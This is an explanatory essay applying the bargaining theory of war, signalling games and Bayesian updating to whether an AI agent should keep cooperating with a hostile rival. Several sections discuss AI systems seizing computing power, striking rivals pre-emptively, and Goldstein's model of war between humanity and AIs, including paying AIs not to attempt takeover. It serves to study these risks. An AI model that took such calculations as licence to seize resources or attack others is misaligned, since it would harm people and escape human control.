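# Whether rational AI agents should cooperate with rivals who appear unwilling to coexist

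## What does it mean for a rival to be unwilling to coexist?

An AI agent is a program that pursues goals by taking actions over time, often alongside other agents with their own goals. When two agents want the same things, such as computing power, money or control over a system, they can agree on how to divide them, or one can try to get rid of the other. Political scientists have studied how states make this choice in the bargaining theory of war. Game theorists have studied simplified versions of it, and writers on AI safety have drawn on both.

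Coexistence requires only that both agents survive and that each keeps some power to pursue its goals. An agent can coexist with a rival that holds a twentieth of the resources and shares none of its values. A rival appears unwilling to coexist when it acts as if it will never accept even this, for example by attacking, turning down every offer, or announcing that only one of the two can remain. The agent facing it then has to decide whether coexistence is impossible and whether it may therefore stop cooperating. The temptation to stop is greatest when the agent is more capable than its rival, because it may expect to win.

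Hostile conduct can come from at least four conditions. Suppose that a rival seizes a cluster of computers that both agents had been using.

- The rival may be implacable, which means that it prefers fighting to every division it could be offered, or would break any deal it made.
- It may be fearful. It would accept sharing, but it expects an attack and took the cluster to protect itself.
- It may be bargaining. It wants a larger share and treats refusal as a way of getting one.
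- It may have misunderstood what the other agent wants, and believe that an agent with a use for a tenth of the cluster is after all of it.

A fearful rival needs assurance, a bargaining rival needs an acceptable offer or a firm refusal, and a mistaken rival needs information. Only an implacable rival makes coexistence impossible, and whether an observer can tell it from the others is a separate question. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar list of five reasons why capable agents end up in destructive conflict, only one of which is malevolence. The agents may also be unable to make credible commitments, have made incompatible ones, hold different notions of fairness, or be wrong about each other's abilities and intentions. The work also argues that intelligent agents do not necessarily bargain well, because bargaining is a distinct skill, and it points to the human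 record of avoidable wars.

### Two games that look alike from outside

Game theory lets us state exactly how a hostile rival differs from a frightened one. In both games below, an agent and its rival choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The numbers are the agent's payoffs.

| Agent's choice | Rival's choice | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
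| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent scores more by defecting whatever it believes the rival will do. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. Two agents that both reason this way get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. So a rival that defects in one round has not shown that it wants conflict. Like the agent, it prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and it would accept an enforceable deal if offered one.

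The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each player does best by matching the other, because cooperating with a cooperator yields 4 rather than 3 and defecting against a defector yields 2 rather than 0. So the agent's choice depends on *q*, the chance that the rival cooperates. Cooperating is worth 4*q* on average and defecting is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 2/3. At a chance of 0.7, cooperating is worth 2.8 and defecting 2.7; at 0.6, they are worth 2.4 and 2.6. A small loss of confidence can therefore turn a cooperator into a defector. A fearful rival makes the same calculation about the agent, and both may defect even though each would prefer mutual cooperation.

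How serious this is depends on whether the two can talk. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) thought that communication would easily resolve a stag hunt, and found it farfetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem. With the payoffs above, he may be too hopeful. An agent that defects gets 3 if its rival cooperates and 2 if its rival defects, so even an agent that plans to defect gains by promising to cooperate. This makes the promise weak evidence, though still stronger than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that expects its rival to believe the promise does better by keeping it.

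### The bargaining range

Both games offer each side two moves, but real rivals can usually divide what they are fighting over in many ways, and Fearon's model includes these divisions. He asked why wars recur despite the losses they cause. If two sides could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that result beforehand and save what the fighting would have destroyed. An explanation of war between rational parties must therefore identify what stops them from reaching such an agreement, not just why one of them expects to gain by fighting.

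In the model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and each side bears a cost whether it wins or loses. Suppose the stronger side has a 0.7 chance of winning and each side's cost is 0.1. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the stronger side and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the weaker. These add up to only 0.8 because fighting uses up the other 0.2. The stronger side gains from any peaceful share above 0.6, and the weaker side gains if it keeps more than 0.2. Both therefore do better than war if the stronger side gets between 0.6 and 0.8, which is called the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, where *p* is the stronger side's chance of winning and *c*A and *c*B are the costs to the stronger and weaker sides.

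The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' costs, so greater strength shifts the range without narrowing it. With a 0.9 chance of victory and the same costs, the stronger side's share runs from 0.8 to the whole prize. It still prefers leaving its rival a tenth to fighting for everything. But the weaker side now expects nothing from war and would give up almost everything to avoid one. Fearon shows that if the stronger side can make a single demand that the other must accept or fight, its best choice is to demand the top of the range. In the model, then, there is always a settlement that both sides prefer to war, but when one side is much stronger, that settlement can leave the other too little to count as coexisting, depending on what the stronger side demands.

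The model can also describe an implacable rival. Fearon assumes that war is costly for both sides, but he mentions an exception, a party that enjoys fighting for its own sake. Such a party has a negative cost of war. Suppose the weaker side gets a benefit of 0.05 from the fight itself. War is now worth 0.35 to it, and the range shrinks to shares between 0.6 and 0.65 for the stronger side. If the benefit is 0.15, the weaker side demands at least 0.45, but the stronger side will give up no more than 0.4, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever one side's benefit from fighting exceeds the other side's cost. Whether a rival is implacable therefore depends partly on its opponent. If war had cost the stronger side 0.2, it would have conceded up to 0.5, enough to satisfy the same rival.

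*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) discusses a historical case of this kind from 1939. In Powell's reading, the British government grew more confident after the occupation of Czechoslovakia that Hitler required more than it was willing to concede over the long run, and this knowledge made war more likely. Powell uses the case to argue against models in which well-informed parties never fight. It is also a fair warning that some rivals are as unwilling to coexist as they appear.

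### How the range can exist and peace still fail

Fearon names three mechanisms that can stop rational parties from settling: private information they have reason to misrepresent, commitment problems, and goods that can't be divided.

Private information can hide the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, for instance when they disagree about who would win. In Fearon's example, two parties bargain over $100, and going to war costs each of them $20. If both think their chances are even, each values war at $30, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much.

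The two sides may instead agree about their relative strength, while one doesn't know how costly the other finds war. Suppose again that the prize is worth 1 and the stronger side has a 0.7 chance of winning. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that war would cost its rival 0.25 and a one-third chance that it would cost 0.1. The rival would accept a demand for 0.8 in either case. It would accept a demand for 0.95 only if its cost were 0.25, and would otherwise fight, leaving the stronger side with an expected 0.6. Demanding 0.95 is therefore worth 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.6, or about 0.83, so the stronger side rationally demands 0.95 despite the one-in-three chance of war. If the rival then fights, it may seem unwilling to compromise at all, although it would have accepted a fifth of the prize and stayed at peace.

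Asking the rival what it would accept does not solve the problem. Fearon shows that if a party faces no penalty for what it announces, it will announce whatever leads the other side to demand the least, regardless of how willing it is to fight. The listener therefore learns nothing from the announcement. An implacable rival would say "I will never share," and a rival holding out for better terms has the same reason to say it.

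Japan attacked Russia in 1904, although Fearon reports that almost all historians who have looked closely at the case agree it would have compromised if Russia had. In his account, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, and they refused real concessions because they thought Japan would not dare to fight. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, so the two sides' estimates added up to more than 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence about the balance of forces but could not use it in the negotiations, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe mere claims and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

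A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because both sides know that one of them will later have reason to break it. This can happen even when neither side is mistaken about anything. The best-known cause is a shift in power, which is relevant to whether a stronger agent should strike early. Commitment problems also underlie the third mechanism.

### Goods that cannot be divided

The bargaining range is a set of possible divisions, so it seems to require something divisible. Two princes cannot each have half a throne. Similarly, two AI agents might have projects that each yield nothing without two thirds of the available computing power. A share of 0.7 for the stronger agent lies within the range calculated above, but the remaining 0.3 would be useless to the weaker agent, so it would have no reason to accept that share rather than fight.

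Fearon accepts that indivisibility could in principle explain a war between rational parties, but doubts that it often does. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that concedes one can gain on another. Payments can also make an indivisible good divisible, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. When nobody proposes such arrangements, Fearon looks for a cause other than the nature of the good. When France and Prussia disputed who should be king of Spain, presumably no one thought of having the candidates alternate, and the reason was political convention rather than the throne being impossible to share.

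Powell goes further and argues that an indivisible good never removes the range. War is itself a lottery for the good, but one in which both sides also suffer losses from fighting. With the figures used so far, fighting gives the stronger side 0.6 and the weaker side 0.2. If they instead draw lots for the whole good, with a 0.7 chance for the stronger side and 0.3 for the weaker, they can expect 0.7 and 0.3, so both do better without dividing it.

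Whichever side loses the draw has reason to break the agreement. If the weaker side loses, it gets nothing by accepting the result, while war is still worth 0.2 to it. If the stronger side loses, accepting the result means giving up a war worth 0.6. Since both sides can foresee this, they may never agree to the draw. Powell compares the situation to arbitration, which spares both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. He concludes that indivisibility is itself a commitment problem.

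Two AIs that can bind themselves to honor the result of a lottery need not go to war over an indivisible good. The question is therefore whether they can make that commitment, rather than what they are fighting over. Even if they can, they may not coexist, because the loser of a lottery for everything is left with nothing unless the two agree beforehand on something it will keep.

### Attitudes to risk

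The calculations above treat a share of 0.6 as worth 0.6. That holds only for an agent whose utility is linear in resources, meaning that each further unit is worth as much to it as the last. Such an agent prefers a 50.001% chance of everything to a certain half, while an agent with diminishing returns prefers the certain half. For example, if an agent's utility is the square root of its share, a certain half is worth about 0.71, so it would gamble only if its chance of getting everything were above 71%. It would accept a certain share of just over a quarter instead of the 50.001% gamble.

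The first of these agents, which is linear, will coexist if its share is large enough. It turns down half the prize for a slightly better than even chance at the whole, provided that the gamble involves no extra loss, but it would accept a 50.002% share. Coexistence becomes harder with agents that have increasing returns, for which each further unit is worth more than the last. The table keeps the 0.7 chance of victory and the loss of 0.1 to each side, now measured in utility, and gives both sides the same attitude.

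| Utility of a share | Least the stronger side accepts | Least the weaker side accepts | Stronger side's share in a peaceful division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (diminishing returns) | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.36 to 0.96 |
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Square (increasing returns) | 0.77 | 0.45 | None |

In the last row, the two minimum shares add up to more than the prize. Fearon excluded such preferences by assumption. He compared a leader who holds them to a compulsive gambler and named Hitler as a statesman who may have held them. Powell's lottery works here too, since two gamblers would both rather draw lots than bear the losses of a war with the same odds, but it is again doubtful that the loser would honor the result.

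An online essay, *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, illustrates the danger with a story about an AI whose utility doubles with every added unit of resources. The AI has taken the whole Earth except for one house, whose owner can destroy the accessible universe if anyone attacks. It estimates its chance of a successful raid at one in eighty billion, attacks, and loses everything. One reader replied that the owner should have offered a lottery with slightly better odds, under which the AI would have handed back the world if it lost. Another pointed out that such agents gamble themselves into ruin, so we are unlikely ever to meet a powerful one. The essay leaves open whether AI systems will be like this. Agents that do the best available thing first will have diminishing returns, but some ways of training might reward late and small improvements so strongly that they produce agents with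 increasing returns.

If developers can influence how an AI values additional resources, they can reach settlements with smaller payments. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to have diminishing returns in resources, so that even a system with hostile goals would choose a modest payment over an attempt to seize power. An AI that values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half of it in exchange for not trying. One of the strongly risk-averse AIs in the proposal would settle for about $394, even if it saw only a 51% chance that humans would pay. The arrangement depends on the AI thinking payment is more likely than victory, so it fails, as Forethought acknowledges, for an AI that is nearly certain to win. Such an AI also has the most reason to question whether it needs its rival.

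### From war between states to war between AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have goals at odds with human ones, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, so if the first side wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to it and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the other side. Both sides do better with peace than with war if the first side's share is between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If *p* is 0.7 and fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, that range is 0.56 to 0.76. On the model alone, the two sides should be able to agree on a peaceful division. Goldstein nonetheless argues, for three main reasons, that there is a significant chance of war.

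One reason humans and AIs might fail to strike a bargain is that they disagree about who would win a war. The outcome is hard to predict because test scores do not translate into chances of victory, humans and AIs have never fought a war, and developers have little insight into how their systems reach their goals. Goldstein recognises that both sides might still arrive at the same estimate. He therefore adds that AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently, that many humans will not take AIs seriously as opponents, and that both sides will have reason to bluff. Another reason is that AI systems may gain power quickly, which makes any bargain struck today hard to trust.

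The remaining reason concerns limits on a war once it has begun. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Mutual restraint gives each side a payoff of 0.4, mutual total war gives each side 0.1, and total war against a restrained opponent gives the attacker 0.3 and the victim 0. Restraint is the better choice once the chance that the other side will hold back exceeds one half. States have often reached that level of trust through conspicuous boundaries, such as a shoreline or the line between soldiers and civilians. These boundaries work because both sides have similar things to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and an attack on a data centre may also be an attack on the human city around it.

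Some of his conclusions carry over to two AIs better than others. The worry about growing power applies in full, perhaps to both agents, since either might improve suddenly. The worry about information applies only in part. Two AIs would also lack a record of past wars and have reason to bluff, but they wouldn't necessarily share the human habit of dismissing AIs as opponents. If developers trained them on similar data by similar methods, their estimates might well agree. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that uncertainty about abilities and objectives can lead AI agents into costly and avoidable conflict, but that the nature of artificial agents may also offer new ways to overcome it. It predicts that as systems become more capable, the incentive to keep secrets will matter more than any technical limit on exchanging information.

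The argument about missing boundaries applies least to conflict between two AIs. Both may depend on chips, electricity and stored copies of themselves, so each could retaliate in kind and recognise which targets the other was sparing. Goldstein partly concedes this when he suggests building AI systems with very different designs to make it harder for them to coordinate against humans. But two AIs would still lack the long history of precedent that human armies use to judge which limits the other side is likely to respect.

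Goldstein also excludes AI systems dramatically more powerful than humans from his analysis. He argues that the costs of conflict dwindle as the gap in power grows, so bargaining models no longer apply, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. In his formula, the bargaining range persists as an agent approaches that level of power, because its width is always *d*, the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. But if an agent has a 99% chance of winning a war that destroys 1% of the prize, the range leaves its rival only between 1% and 2% of everything. The agent gains almost nothing by sparing its rival, and would see no gain if it slightly underestimated the damage of a war.

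## Can hostile behaviour show that a rival will never accept coexistence?

An agent has to judge from its rival's attacks, refusals and threats whether the rival is implacable, meaning that it would never keep a deal, because the agent cannot observe this directly. If we suppose for now that the rival is either implacable or fearful, the agent has to decide how sure it must be that the rival is implacable before it stops cooperating, and how much each hostile act should add to its confidence.

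### The belief at which cooperation stops paying

In the running example, the stronger agent has a 0.7 chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 by fighting, so war now is worth 0.6 to it. Suppose it can offer a deal that gives it 0.75 of the prize, which lies inside the bargaining range. A fearful rival would keep the deal, but an implacable one would use the peace to prepare a surprise attack. That attack would cut the agent's chance of winning to 0.55, leaving it with 0.45 after the same 0.1 loss from fighting.

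If *b* is the probability that the rival is implacable, the deal is worth 0.75(1 − *b*) + 0.45*b*, or 0.75 − 0.3*b*. Fighting is worth 0.6, so the two options are equal when *b* is 0.5. The agent should offer the deal when *b* is lower and fight when it is higher.

The threshold is one half because the agent gains 0.15 over fighting if the rival keeps the deal and loses 0.15 if the rival breaks it. In general, the threshold is (*K* − *F*)/(*K* − *B*), where *K* is the value of a kept deal, *F* is the value of fighting now and *B* is the value of a broken deal. If a surprise attack would destroy the agent, so that *B* is 0, the threshold falls to 0.15/0.75, or 0.2. The agent should then fight a rival that it thinks is four times as likely to be fearful as implacable.

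Two agents can agree about a rival and still be right to treat it differently if one is more vulnerable than the other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government, so it could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions and then stop it. Austria had strong powers on every side and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor revealed itself. Austria therefore claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs, which Britain rejected.

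### How much each hostile act should count

An agent can use Bayes' rule to revise its belief that a rival is implacable. It multiplies the odds that the rival is implacable by the probability that an implacable rival would do what the agent has just seen, divided by the probability that a fearful one would. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and that in any week an implacable rival attacks with probability 0.8 and a fearful one with probability 0.3. An attack multiplies the odds by 8/3, giving 8 to 27, or a belief of 0.23. The first column of beliefs in the table continues this calculation, and the other two repeat it for a fearful rival that attacks more often.

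| Attacks seen | Fearful rival attacks with probability 0.3 | With probability 0.6 | With probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

In the first case, the third attack raises the agent's estimate of the probability that its rival is implacable above the threshold of 0.5. One peaceful week would then lower the estimate to 0.38, because a fearful rival is three and a half times as likely as an implacable one to let a week pass without attacking. The number of attacks needed to cross the threshold also depends on the agent's starting estimate. It is one for an agent that starts at 0.3 and five for an agent that starts at 0.01.

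The calculation assumes that each attack is independent evidence, but attacks often have the same cause. If one false alarm convinced a fearful rival that it was about to be destroyed, and it attacked three times in the following days, the agent learns little more from all three attacks than from the first. Some attacks may also be accidents, which is why successful strategies in repeated games often forgive a few.

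In the last column, the most troubling case, a fearful rival attacks just as often as an implacable one, so the agent learns nothing about which kind it faces, however many attacks it suffers. This can happen when the agent has been locking the rival out of shared systems and building up its own means of attack, which gives a fearful rival good reason to strike. An agent that overlooks its own part in this will keep using the first column. After three attacks, it will put the chance that its rival is implacable at 0.68, when it has no grounds for going above 0.1.

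### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. Jervis points out that people can bar their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states often lack such harmless measures. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary Edward Grey argued that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. He was right about Berlin, but the Germans knew that their trade and colonies were vulnerable to the British fleet.

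The dilemma gets worse when the agents in it don't recognise it. An agent that knows its own weapons are for defence may assume that its rival knows this too, and conclude that only an aggressor would object to them. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty had a guilty conscience. In the table's terms, he set the probability that a fearful rival would protest close to zero, so a protest becomes near proof of hostile intentions.

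In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) suggested that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He thought leaders had wrongly believed that others were planning major acts against them more often than they had been lulled by an aggressor. This was his impression of history rather than a count of cases, and there is no comparable record for AI agents. He added that correcting this bias might not serve leaders' interests, since wrongly trusting an aggressor can do more harm than an unnecessary arms race. That is a good reason for a vulnerable agent to have a low threshold for protecting itself. But if it also exaggerates the probability that its rival is implacable, it counts the danger of misplaced trust twice.

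### Why the same conduct fits opposite explanations

Jervis later set out two models of how conflicts start, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares. In the spiral model, one side punishes the other in the hope of better behaviour. The punishment frightens or angers the other side into becoming more aggressive, and the first side decides it should have punished harder. In the deterrence model, one side makes concessions in the hope of better behaviour. The other side infers that threats work and makes more of them, until it ignores a warning that turns out to be serious. Conciliation is the right response if the spiral model applies and firmness if the deterrence model does, and choosing the wrong one makes matters worse.

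Suppose a rival has seized part of a shared computing cluster. The agent responds by cutting off the rival's access to some data, and the rival seizes more. The spiral model and the deterrence model both fit everything the agent has seen. On the spiral model, the rival wanted security and seized more because the agent frightened it. On the deterrence model, the agent had given way too often for the rival to take the punishment seriously.

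Historians face the same difficulty even though they have far more evidence. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, writes that behaviour alone rarely settles whether a state acts from fear or from the hope of gain. If it did, states would presumably notice when they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. Scholars have to search archives for what leaders privately thought, and they still disagree about the First World War. The answer can also depend on how far back one traces a motive. The Soviet leader Khrushchev seems to have put missiles in Cuba partly to press the United States over West Berlin. That looks offensive, but Jervis thinks Khrushchev cared about Berlin largely for reasons that look defensive, since he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.

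Always assuming that the rival is fearful would be a risky response to this ambiguity. British leaders came close to doing so in the 1930s. Jervis says that, partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War, they thought Hitler wanted to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted security. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, conciliation is especially risky when the other side is an aggressor and knows it, when it is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, or when it demands something that would help it take more later. Computing power could easily meet the last condition, because a rival can use what it gains to improve itself or to attack. An agent that wants to test its rival's intentions with a concession should therefore offer something that adds little to the rival's strength.

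### Concessions that separate the types

The agent can seek better evidence by giving the rival an opportunity to do something that a fearful rival would do and an implacable one would not. Such an act is a costly signal, which reveals an agent's intentions because an agent with different intentions would lose too much by sending it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are.

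Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned a version of Kydd's model into a laboratory game. Two players meet for two rounds and choose each time whether to cooperate or defect. Benign players have stag-hunt preferences, so they like mutual cooperation best. Hostile players have the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma and would rather exploit a cooperator. Each player knows its own type and only the probability that the other is benign. These are the payoffs in the second round:

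| Own choice | Other's choice | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Defect | Cooperate | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Defect | Defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Cooperate | Defect | $0 | $0 |

The first round's payoffs are the second round's multiplied by a factor that can make the first round less or more important. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the other player is benign. A hostile player that cooperates in the first round always gives up *s*, whichever type it meets. In return, it may win a benign player's trust and exploit that player in the second round, earning $1 instead of 33 cents. A one-in-three chance of an extra 67 cents is worth about 22 cents, so the hostile player will pretend to be benign if *s* is less than that.

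If a benign player cooperates and the other player is also benign, it gains *s* at once and a further 67 cents from cooperation in the second round. If the other player is hostile, it loses *s*. The chance that the other player is benign is one in three, so cooperating is worth the risk as long as *s* is below 67 cents. When *s* is between 22 and 67 cents, only benign players cooperate in the first round, so each player learns whether the other is benign or hostile.

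Kydd concludes, optimistically, that some such range exists however little the players trust each other. This is true with the payoffs above, but the range can become very narrow. If there is only a one in ten chance that the other player is benign, *s* must be between 6.7 and 8.3 cents. Two agents that distrust each other this much would need to know each other's payoffs almost exactly to choose the right stakes.

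People playing the game did worse than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes collected 8,046 observations from 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates. As Kydd's theory implies, pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round had intermediate stakes. Cooperation was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made up less than 60 percent of those who cooperated in the first round at the smallest stakes, compared with nearly 85 percent at the largest. But when initial trust was low, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

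In the model, only a hostile player defects at intermediate stakes, but many of the players who defected in the laboratory were benign and afraid to take the risk. AI agents might calculate better than students playing for small sums, or might make different mistakes, but the result still suggests that a failed test is weaker evidence of hostility than the model implies.

### When a test is worth its price

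The agent that has suffered three attacks puts the chance that its rival is implacable at 0.68. If it had to choose now, it would fight, with an expected payoff of 0.6. Suppose it could first make a small concession that would reveal the rival's type for certain. If the rival turned out to be fearful, which has a 0.32 chance, the agent would make the deal and get 0.75 instead of 0.6. The test is therefore worth 0.32 × 0.15, or about 0.05, and the agent should make the concession if it expects to lose less than that by doing so.

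A realistic test is worth less. If a fearful rival returns the concession 70 percent of the time and an implacable one 20 percent, the agent has a 36 percent chance of seeing it returned. If that happens, the agent's belief that the rival is implacable falls to 0.38, and the deal is worth about 0.64 to the agent. The test is therefore worth only about 0.013. It would be worth nothing to an agent whose belief started at 0.95, because a returned concession would lower that belief only to 0.84 and the agent would still fight.

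Rivals can also repeat small tests. Jervis notes that breaking one large transaction into many small ones lets each side see whether the other has cooperated before it risks more. Each side would gain little from a single betrayal compared with what it would lose if the exchanges stopped. For example, two agents sharing a cluster could hand over access for an hour at a time instead of for a year.

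### When an implacable rival pretends

A series of small concessions is safe for the agent, but a hostile rival can easily make them too. In the laboratory game, hostile players had reason to cooperate in the first round whenever it cost them less than 22 cents, since they could make up the loss by betraying the other player later. That limit rises with what they stand to gain, so if all the second-round payoffs were ten times as large, a hostile player would give up as much as $2.22 to win the other's trust. A rival that expects to become much stronger may therefore behave well for a long time, even if it must give up a lot. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises this problem for a state that might gain overwhelming power from AI, since an aggressive state could act with restraint until it had that power.

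A patient, implacable rival that is weaker than the agent has good reason to hide its intentions until it can win, so open hostility can be evidence that a rival is not implacable. Suppose such a rival would attack openly in only 20 percent of weeks, while a fearful rival would panic and attack in 30 percent. If the agent starts with a 0.1 probability that its rival is implacable, the first attack should lower it to about 0.07, and each further attack should lower it more. This reasoning doesn't apply to rivals that are impulsive, think they are already strong enough, or have announced their aims so publicly that concealment is pointless. But an agent that is much more capable than its rival should consider whether an enemy intent on destroying it would attack so openly.

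Good behaviour is least informative when the rival is weak and expects to grow. It becomes more informative if the rival gives up something it would need for a later attack, because that reduces what it could gain by betrayal. Jervis makes a similar point about weapons. When defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, states that want only security can show it by what they buy. The distinction is often blurred because attackers use defences too. Hitler built fortifications, and Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops. Still, a long-range missile is harder to explain as a precaution than a fixed gun. Similarly, an agent would learn more from a rival giving up a stolen set of passwords than from its promise not to use them.

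### What would show that a rival will never coexist

So far the agent has been estimating a probability. The claim that a rival will *never* accept coexistence is much stronger, because it covers every division the agent could offer, every means of enforcing a deal, and all of the future.

A rival that turns down a quarter of the prize either wants more than a quarter or doubts that it would receive it. In the running example, the agent would give up as much as 0.4 of the prize rather than fight, so it cannot know that no acceptable division exists until the rival has refused about that much. Even then, the rival may be holding out for better terms. Its refusal is more convincing if it keeps refusing while the conflict is doing it serious harm, and if the agent has already shown that it will not offer more.

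A rival that betrays every promise has shown that its promises can't be trusted, but it might still accept coexistence under an agreement backed by inspections, deposits or a third party. The hostile players in Kydd's model will betray a trusting partner but, like anyone in a Prisoner's Dilemma, would accept a deal that neither side could break. If nothing can enforce such a deal, the agent has to treat the rival as implacable for the time being.

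Patell and Guest point out that the usual models of costly signals assume that a state's type is fixed, although leaders and their aims change. They raise this as a reason why a friendly signal may fail to reassure. For the same reason, proof that a rival is implacable today doesn't show that it will still be implacable next year. This matters at least as much for an AI rival, whose developers might retrain or replace it.

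Some evidence does bear on the stronger claim that a rival will never accept coexistence. Jervis argues that when we choose between two theories, only evidence that one of them cannot explain should count, and that people often forget this. While Hitler demanded only areas inhabited by Germans, his conduct fitted both unlimited ambition and a wish to unite all Germans. His takeover of Czechoslovakia did not fit a wish to unite Germans, and it convinced the appeasers that he had to be stopped. The agent should look for acts that a rival would have no reason to commit out of fear or to gain a better bargain. For example, the rival might destroy a resource that neither side could use as a weapon, after the agent had offered to hand it over. But even the takeover of Czechoslovakia did not show that Hitler would never accept coexistence, because it ruled out only one limited aim.

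The agent also needs to know what the rival believed when it acted. Many in the West took North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 as evidence that Stalin would run high risks to expand communist rule. According to Jervis, it now seems clear that Stalin approved the invasion only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. An attack by someone who expects no resistance doesn't show that he would rather fight than compromise.

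The best evidence of whether a rival AI could ever accept coexistence might be its code, training records or private reasoning, if the agent could obtain them and be sure they were genuine. If the rival were a very simple program, this evidence might show that it attacks under all conditions, and the agent could then conclude with some confidence that it would never accept coexistence. The evidence is unlikely to be as clear for a complicated system.

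Coexistence can be impossible even when neither side wants conquest. If two agents each feel safe only when they control more than half of the computing power, no division can make both feel safe. Jervis calls the general problem a "deep" security dilemma. He warns that conciliating a state whose insecurity cannot be relieved is as dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. Such a rival starts out fearful, but if it would break any deal to feel safe, it is implacable in practice. On one interpretation of the Cold War, the two social systems threatened each other simply by existing. Even if so, the superpowers avoided a direct war for four decades, until one of them collapsed. An agent may therefore be right that no lasting settlement is possible and still be better off without a war.

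### Acting before the evidence is complete

An agent can rarely prove that its rival will never accept coexistence, and sometimes it must act without proof. It needs less evidence for actions it can undo. Suppose that suspending a shared project would lower the agent's payoff by 0.02 if the rival is fearful, but raise it by 0.15 if the rival is implacable, because suspension would prevent a surprise attack. Suspension is then the better choice if the probability that the rival is implacable exceeds 0.02/0.17, or about 0.12. In the original example, one attack is enough to justify suspension. If the agent is wrong, it can resume the project, though the suspension may have frightened the rival. The agent can reduce that risk by stating the conditions under which it would resume the project.

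Destroying the rival is different because the agent can't undo it if it was a mistake, or learn anything more about the rival. The threshold of 0.5 applies when the agent must choose immediately between a deal and a war. Suppose instead that the agent can wait until it discovers the rival's type, but that an implacable rival would strike first during the wait with probability *h*. By waiting, the agent gains 0.15 if the rival is fearful, because it avoids a needless war, and loses 0.15 if the rival is implacable and strikes. So waiting is better when *h* is less than (1 − *b*)/*b*. If *b* is 0.68, the agent should wait unless *h* is above about 47 percent.

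The same condition shows how much confidence an irreversible attack requires. If *h* is 0.1, the agent should attack only when its belief exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91. In the updating example, its belief passes 0.5 after the rival's third attack but doesn't pass 0.91 until the fifth. If *h* is 1, so that an implacable rival is sure to strike during the wait, the threshold returns to 0.5.

These figures somewhat overstate the case for waiting, since they are based on the assumptions that the agent will learn the truth by the end of the wait and that a fearful rival won't attack in the meantime. A fearful rival might well attack if it sees the agent preparing for war. Waiting is also much more dangerous for an agent that a surprise attack would destroy. At a belief of 0.68, such an agent can tolerate only a 12 percent chance that an implacable rival would strike during the wait. Austria was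 closer to this position than Britain was.

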